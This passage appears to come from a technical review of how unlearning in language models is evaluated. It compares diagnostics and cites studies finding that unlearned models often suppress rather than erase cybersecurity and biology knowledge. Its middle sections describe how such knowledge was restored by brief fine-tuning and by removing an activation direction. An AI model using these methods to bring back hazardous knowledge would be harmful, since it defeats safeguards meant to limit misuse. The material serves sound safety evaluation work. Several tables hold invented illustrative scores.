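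| Method | Exact memorisation, forget | Exact memorisation, retain | Answer probability, retain | Change in MMLU (points) | Localisation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 37.1 | 69.2 | 1.5 | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 1.6 | 100 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 9.8 | 100 | 100 | −28.8 | 0.512 |
| Oracle | 1.6 | 100 | 99.9 | −1.5 | 0.911 |

The pattern held for all four kinds of personal detail and both model sizes. AlphaEdit and MemFlex never exceeded 0.501, SimNPO ranged from 0.512 to 0.516, and the oracle ranged from 0.910 to 0.915. The existing methods could suppress the facts without concentrating their changes on the weights that had learned them.

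Knowing the right weights also seems to limit the damage. SimNPO kept every retained detail in the larger model but lost 29 points on MMLU, whereas the oracle lost 1.5. MemFlex's damage appears only in the probability of whole retained answers, which fell almost to zero even though the correct token was still the model's top choice at every position.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the masks are scattered at random over individual weights, so no layer or component holds much more of the forget set than any other. AlphaEdit and MemFlex work by choosing components, so they had little to locate in these models. Boglioni and colleagues checked precision within the components that each method could edit and found no improvement, but they did not test the methods on facts stored in whole components. Second, they used different kinds of detail for the forget and retain questions, because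 some methods did badly when both sets used the same kind. This makes the two sets easier to separate than closely related sets would be.

A low score in LACUNA shows that a method failed to find facts in artificially chosen weights. The method might not fail in the same way on an ordinary model, where knowledge may be spread more widely, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Choosing a diagnostic

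The four diagnostics answer different questions, so a developer could reasonably use more than one.

| Diagnostic | What it needs | Main cost | Use during a run | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNCD | Questions tagged by concept, and answers from many checkpoints | Writing the questions, then 100 to 5,000 answers per checkpoint | Practical | It reports a lost concept that the model can still explain |
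| PreUnlearn | The texts, and results from earlier runs with the same model and method | 100 unlearning runs to train the predictor, then very little | None, since it works before the run | It predicts heavy damage that the run doesn't cause |
| TRIAGE | Access to the weights, and three bodies of text | 2 to 3 hours per checkpoint, or 9 to 10 for the 32-billion-parameter model | Possible but slow | It reports collateral damage when related knowledge is intact in every format tested |
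| LACUNA | Specially trained models with known masks | Continued pretraining on nearly 8 billion tokens | Possible, but only on its own models | It gives low precision to a method that removes the facts and harms nothing else |

UNCD is the easiest method to repeat because its multiple-choice questions require no text generation. Its four checkpoints already give a rough trajectory for each concept. An evaluator could test more often, but one of UNCD's diagnosis models learns separate parameters for every checkpoint and would need refitting each time.

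TRIAGE is hard to use in this way because running it on four checkpoints would add 8 to 12 hours on the smaller models, while the unlearning runs themselves took only 10 to 15 minutes. Much of that added time probably goes to a companion measure of the curvature of the loss, which the classes don't depend on. That measure needs eight gradient calculations for each batch of text and CoFi needs one, so a version with CoFi alone should be considerably faster.

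PreUnlearn is worthwhile only for a developer who expects many deletion requests for the same model. For one combination of model and method, its 100 checkpoints took about 1.5 terabytes of storage. A developer with a single request could instead measure the distance between the forget set and the text to be kept, which provides much of the predictive signal. The developer could then write extra retain questions about the closest subjects, track those subjects during the run with UNCD-style scoring, and use TRIAGE only on the few checkpoints under serious consideration. Nobody has tested this combination.

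UNCD, PreUnlearn and TRIAGE can also produce false alarms because they use the original model for comparison instead of a retrained one. The risk is small for PreUnlearn, because leaving 50 Wikipedia passages out of pretraining would hardly affect a model's knowledge of other topics. It is much larger for UNCD-Cyber and WMDP, because a model that had never read anything about cyberattacks would probably know less about computer security in general.

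## What happens after unlearning stops

A developer who has chosen a checkpoint may later fine-tune it for a new task, compress it or remove other knowledge from it. Each change can raise the forget score again, because a model may stop producing knowledge that its weights still hold. Measurements made after the unlearning run extend the trajectory and help show whether the run removed the knowledge or only suppressed it. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, no standard evaluation reliably tells the two apart.

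### Correct answers that a model no longer gives

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that had unlearned WMDP's cybersecurity material and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The figures come from a Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). On the usual multiple-choice test, where models answer with a letter, some scored close to the guessing level of 25%. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In this test, 14 of 23 models still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

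A model that had never read about cyberattacks would also rank some correct answers first, based on general knowledge or the wording of the options, but nobody knows how many without a retrained reference model for comparison.

Editing the models' activations gives stronger evidence. The unlearning methods K-FADE and CUT had shifted activations on cybersecurity questions in one common direction. Removing only that shift raised the share of questions on which the models ranked the correct answer first from 32–47% to 72–84%. A single direction cannot contain the answers to hundreds of different questions, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

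Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR seemed to act near the output. Earlier layers still computed the answer, but the last layers suppressed it. Some neurons that respond to all kinds of text had become 3 to 50 times as active, or hundreds of times as active with TAR.

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) found that models unlearned using methods with near-perfect forget quality still disclosed much of the material when questioned differently. Microsoft Research presented the work, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, in November 2026.

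### Relearning curves

To draw a relearning curve, an evaluator briefly fine-tunes the unlearned model and records the forget score after each step, then does the same with the retrained reference. If the unlearned model regains the facts much faster than the reference learns them, unlearning probably left some of the knowledge in the model.

The following scores are invented. The original model scored 0.95.

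| Relearning step | Suppressed knowledge | Retrained reference | Collapsed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

Before relearning, the model with suppressed knowledge appears to know less than the reference. After one step it appears to know more, and by step 5 the two are level. The evaluation interval therefore matters here too. Dorna and colleagues' relearning score, the ratio of the two models' gains, would be 0.20 (0.09/0.45) after one step and 0.69 (0.59/0.85) after five.

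Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) show in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* that a model retrained without the forgotten TOFU answers gives them widely varying probabilities, depending on how well the remaining data explain each one. The retrained model is therefore already close to the right answer on some questions, so comparing models question by question is safer than relying on an average curve.

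If the fine-tuning data contain the forgotten facts, a rise in accuracy may simply mean that the model has learned them again. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) proposes that a test should add as little information to the model as possible. One solution is to fine-tune on some of the forgotten facts and test the model on others that can't be inferred from them. 新智元 describes a 2024 experiment of this kind, in which accuracy on the facts left out of fine-tuning returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

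### Relearning delay as a training target

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, reduce the curve to one number. Let $\Phi(k)$ be the model's error on the forget set after $k$ relearning steps and $\Phi^*$ the error it would eventually reach. The delay over $K$ steps is

$$\text{RCD} = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \big(\Phi(k) - \Phi^*\big).$$

In the invented example, if the error is 1 minus the score and $\Phi^*$ is 0.05, the delay is 1.46 for the suppressed model, 1.79 for the reference and 3.70 for the collapsed model. More than half of the suppressed model's delay comes from step 0, before any relearning.

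Tran and Woo train their models to make the delay as long as possible. For a convex loss, which has no separate valleys, and relearning by plain gradient descent, they prove that

$$\text{RCD} \le \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_d}\,\big(L(\theta_u) - L^*\big),$$

where $L(\theta_u)$ is the unlearned model's loss on the forget set and $L^*$ is the lowest possible loss. The values $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_d$ measure how sharply the loss curves in its steepest and flattest directions. When they differ greatly, gradient descent needs short steps to stay stable in the steep direction and so makes slow progress in the flat one.

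Their method tries to raise both factors. It is gradient difference with one addition, which is that every step mixes the weights with fresh random noise:

$$\theta_t = \alpha\,\theta_{t-1} + (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{noise}} - \eta\, g_r + c\,\eta\, g_f.$$

With $\alpha = 0.99$, the mixing alone would shrink the original weights to 61% of their size after 50 steps, and training on the retain set has to repair the damage.

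The theorem only weakly supports the method because raising an upper limit allows a longer delay but does not cause one. In a model with far more weights than forget examples, $\lambda_d$ is typically zero, so the limit is infinite. Tran and Woo report better resistance to relearning for image classifiers and image generators. Retain data are easier to supply for these models than for a language model's pretraining.

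If the standard is a retrained reference, a better target would be the reference's own delay, or a similar delay on new facts that neither model has seen. The longest possible delay is the wrong goal, since the collapsed model in the example has twice the reference's delay because it has trouble learning anything.

### Recovery that is not recovered knowledge

A forget score can also rise because the model's general abilities recover. In 2026, one researcher took six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had unlearned WMDP's biology material and fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original model scored 73.2% on the biology material. ILU marks variants of RMU and NPO, and IDK-AP trains a model to say it doesn't know.

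| Method | Biology, before | Biology, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 | 69.5 | 62.5 | 59.2 |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0 | 57.8 | 65.3 | 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.8 | 49.3 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2 | 44.3 | 54.7 | 57.1 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2 | 40.4 | 47.3 | 41.1 |
| Gradient difference | 26.4 | 54.1 | 24.9 | 54.7 |

The RMU model regained 92% of its lost biology score while its MMLU score fell slightly, so general improvement cannot explain the change. The gradient-difference model gained about as much on MMLU as on biology. It had scored around chance on both tests before fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning repaired a collapsed model. But the fine-tuning used mathematics problems, which teach no biology, so the weights probably still contained much of the knowledge needed to answer the biology questions.

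The other objection is that a multiple-choice test can count meaningless text as a correct answer. In a separate experiment, the researcher tried to restore the answers by removing a direction from the activations, much as Shone and Dunlap did. This raised the NPO model's biology score from 26.6% to 56.4%, but the model wrote incoherent text no matter what it was asked.

For the two RMU models, the researcher read the explanations for newly correct answers and compared them with those for answers that had been correct all along.

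| Answers | Explanation supports the answer | Correct option without support | Contradictory or incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, newly correct | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| RMU, correct throughout | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| RMU with ILU, newly correct | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| RMU with ILU, correct throughout | 60% | 10% | 30% |

Fewer than half of the recovered answers had a sound explanation. But many of the answers that never changed also had bad explanations, while about 7% of the original model's explanations were contradictory. Unlearning had therefore damaged the models' ability to explain even what they still knew, and the 40% figure probably understates how much knowledge came back. The samples were small, and there was only one model per method.

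The NPO model's score of 56% is too far above the 25% expected from guessing to be due to chance, so its weights contained information about the answers that the model could not express in writing. Such a model poses less risk of misuse than one that can explain the answers, but further fine-tuning might restore its ability to write.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025, revised for a 2026 conference) classifies forgetting by whether relearning undoes it. The researchers compared the original model with the unlearned model before and after a short round of fine-tuning, which used no more data than the forget set contained. They call forgetting reversible if the forget score returns almost to its original level. They also distinguish catastrophic from non-catastrophic forgetting, which gives four types in all.

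| Type | After unlearning | After relearning | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, not catastrophic | Only the forget score falls | It returns | Single requests, and NPO after six requests |
| Reversible, catastrophic | Both scores fall | Both return | Gradient ascent and random labels at moderate settings |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | Both scores fall | Both stay low | Up to about 100 requests at a high learning rate |
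| Irreversible, not catastrophic | Only the forget score falls | It stays low | One apparent case |

The last type is the goal of unlearning, and the researchers found it exceptionally hard to achieve.

The single-request experiments removed scientific abstracts and computer code from Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter model. Gradient ascent with a prediction penalty lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 66.2% and 71.0%, depending on the learning rate. Training on the forget set for one pass brought accuracy back to about 77%.

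The paper describes the loss of retained accuracy in these runs as a modest 2% to 5%, but its table shows larger losses for this method. At the highest learning rate, retained accuracy fell by 12.8 points and forget accuracy by 12.7. Forgetting was neither deep nor selective, so its easy reversal is weak evidence of what would happen after a thorough and selective run.

The definition also uses the original model as its standard, rather than one retrained without the forget set. A model that had never seen the forget set would also improve after one training pass over it. In several runs with successive requests, the relearned model did better than the original. The researchers suggest that unlearning had strengthened the relevant features, but a simpler explanation is that the model had received extra training on the forget set.

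Relearning from other text avoids most of this problem. The 2025 version reported that forget, retained and unrelated text restored the model's internal representations about equally well. The 2026 version reports that forget text clearly works faster than the other two. Some of the fast recovery may therefore have been new learning, but recovery from unrelated text still suggests that the knowledge was suppressed.

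The researchers used four main measures to look for lasting changes inside the model. They ran the same texts through each version and recorded the activations at every layer:

- **PCA similarity** finds the direction in which the activations vary most and takes the cosine of the angle between the original direction and the new one.
- **PCA shift** measures how far the average activation has moved along that direction.
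- **Centred kernel alignment (CKA)** checks whether texts that had similar activations before still do. It is 1 if the pattern is unchanged and close to 0 if the two patterns are unrelated.
- **Fisher information** is the average squared gradient, which TRIAGE also uses.

A fifth measure, the mean PCA distance, summarises the drift in one number. After gentle unlearning, similarity and CKA stayed high, even in some models whose accuracy had collapsed, and relearning restored them. After strong unlearning, CKA fell sharply in the deep layers and did not fully recover.

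The 2025 version incorrectly describes a PCA similarity near −1 as a direction almost at right angles to the original. A right angle would give 0, and −1 means the same line pointing the opposite way. Because the sign of a PCA direction is arbitrary, a fall from 1 to −1 may mean that nothing changed, so CKA is the more reliable measure.

The proposed explanation is that reversible forgetting changes a few layers and irreversible forgetting changes many. If two linear layers have weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ and unlearning adds $E_1$ and $E_2$, the output changes by

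$$(W_2 + E_2)(W_1 + E_1) - W_2 W_1 = E_2 W_1 + W_2 E_1 + E_2 E_1.$$

When only the last layer changes, $E_2 W_1$ is the only term left and the earlier layer's features are intact, so a small edit near the output can ruin the scores without altering the knowledge. When both layers change, the changes also multiply each other. If each of 32 layers changes by up to 10%, the limit on the combined change is about 200 times the limit for a change in one layer. This does not prove that fine-tuning cannot undo a large change.

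"Irreversible" therefore means that a particular amount of fine-tuning failed to restore the model. More steps might have worked, and a badly damaged model may be slow to learn any material, forgotten or new. Failure to recover knowledge with weaker tests is even less evidence of permanent loss. In the models that had collapsed reversibly, changed prompts, compression and five worked examples in the prompt all failed to bring the knowledge back, but fine-tuning succeeded.

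### Successive deletion requests

The developer of a deployed model may receive many deletion requests over time. Each request adds another unlearning run, which starts from the model the previous run produced. The trajectory then has two time axes: the steps within each run and the number of requests so far.

Let $F_i^{(j)}$ be the forget score on the $i$-th target after request $j$, and $R^{(j)}$ the retain score at that point. Forgetting rebound is the rise in an earlier target's score since its own run ended, and retain stability is the share of the original retain score that remains:

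$$B_i^{(j)} = F_i^{(j)} - F_i^{(i)} \quad (j > i), \qquad S^{(j)} = \frac{R^{(j)}}{R^{(0)}}.$$

The next scores are also invented.

| After request | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Retain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.74 |

After the third request, target 1 has rebounded by 0.27 and retain stability is 82%. Someone who tested only the newest target each time would record 0.35, 0.36 and 0.34 and see no problem.

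A model could plausibly relearn an earlier unlearning target because each new run usually trains on retained text again. If that text produces gradients similar to the target's, training on it can restore the target, and nothing in the new objective prevents this.

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Forget-Recover Network for Continual LLM Unlearning*, suggest that forgotten knowledge also moves. They scored a model's channels, the separate outputs of its weight matrices, by their relevance to each unlearning request. By requests 16 to 20, only a small share of the most relevant channels were ones that had been most relevant at the start. But each request had its own examples to forget, which may be why the relevant channels changed.

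The TFR-Net method leaves the model's weights unchanged and turns down channels that stay relevant across several forgetting requests. It also turns some idle channels back up to protect the abilities the model should keep. LLM-Eraser, an earlier method, removes selected parts of the model. The table gives accuracy in percent over 20 requests to forget arithmetic.

| Method | Forget, average | Forget, final | Retained, average |
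|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 89.5 | 90.0 | 66.4 |
| SimNPO | 81.3 | 80.0 | 65.7 |
| LLM-Eraser | 13.3 | 0.0 | 34.3 |
| TFR-Net | 23.8 | 0.0 | 51.9 |

The two methods that removed the most target knowledge also lost the most other knowledge, although TFR-Net lost much less of it than LLM-Eraser. These averages do not report the first target separately, so they cannot show whether knowledge of it returned. The paper's overall score also keeps rising as forget accuracy falls to zero. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on its yes-or-no questions, so a model that retained the answers and avoided giving them would score higher than one that had forgotten them and guessed.

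*A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts models that answer questions about images through 100 unlearning requests. Its method, MCU, trains a separate LoRA correction for each request, always starting from the original model, and merges the corrections into one. Each cell gives Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on image questions, first about the current batch of targets and then about retained subjects.

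| Method | 10 requests | 20 requests | 50 requests | 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.1 / 88.9 | 87.9 / 88.4 | 89.0 / 88.6 | 89.1 / 88.1 |
| Gradient difference | 69.3 / 71.6 | 21.8 / 60.0 | 15.2 / 47.8 | 25.3 / 45.5 |
| MCU | 23.7 / 91.6 | 29.4 / 86.1 | 31.4 / 85.4 | 28.7 / 75.6 |

Retained ability declined under both methods, but much faster with gradient difference. With a prediction penalty, retained accuracy fell from 79.3% after 10 requests to 13.8% after 50, and the run had no valid result at 100. Plain gradient ascent and NPO had already failed by the tenth request. An evaluation after 10 requests would have missed most of MCU's loss too.

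The researchers describe rebound, the return of earlier targets, as a weakness of updating the same model repeatedly. But these scores cover only the current batch, so the evidence for rebound is much weaker than the evidence that retained ability erodes.

In another experiment, they left one request's correction out of the merge and tested the model on that request's target. The model had still partly forgotten it. The researchers see this as useful transfer between requests, but it also means that the corrections suppress subjects they weren't meant to remove. A target may then seem to stay forgotten because later requests suppress similar subjects.

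Measuring rebound fully requires testing the newest target and every earlier one after each request, which takes 210 tests for 20 requests and 5,050 for 100. Testing only the newest target, the first one and a random sample of nine others would take at most 1,100 tests for 100 requests. The sample should change each time, and the retain questions should include subjects close to the earlier targets.
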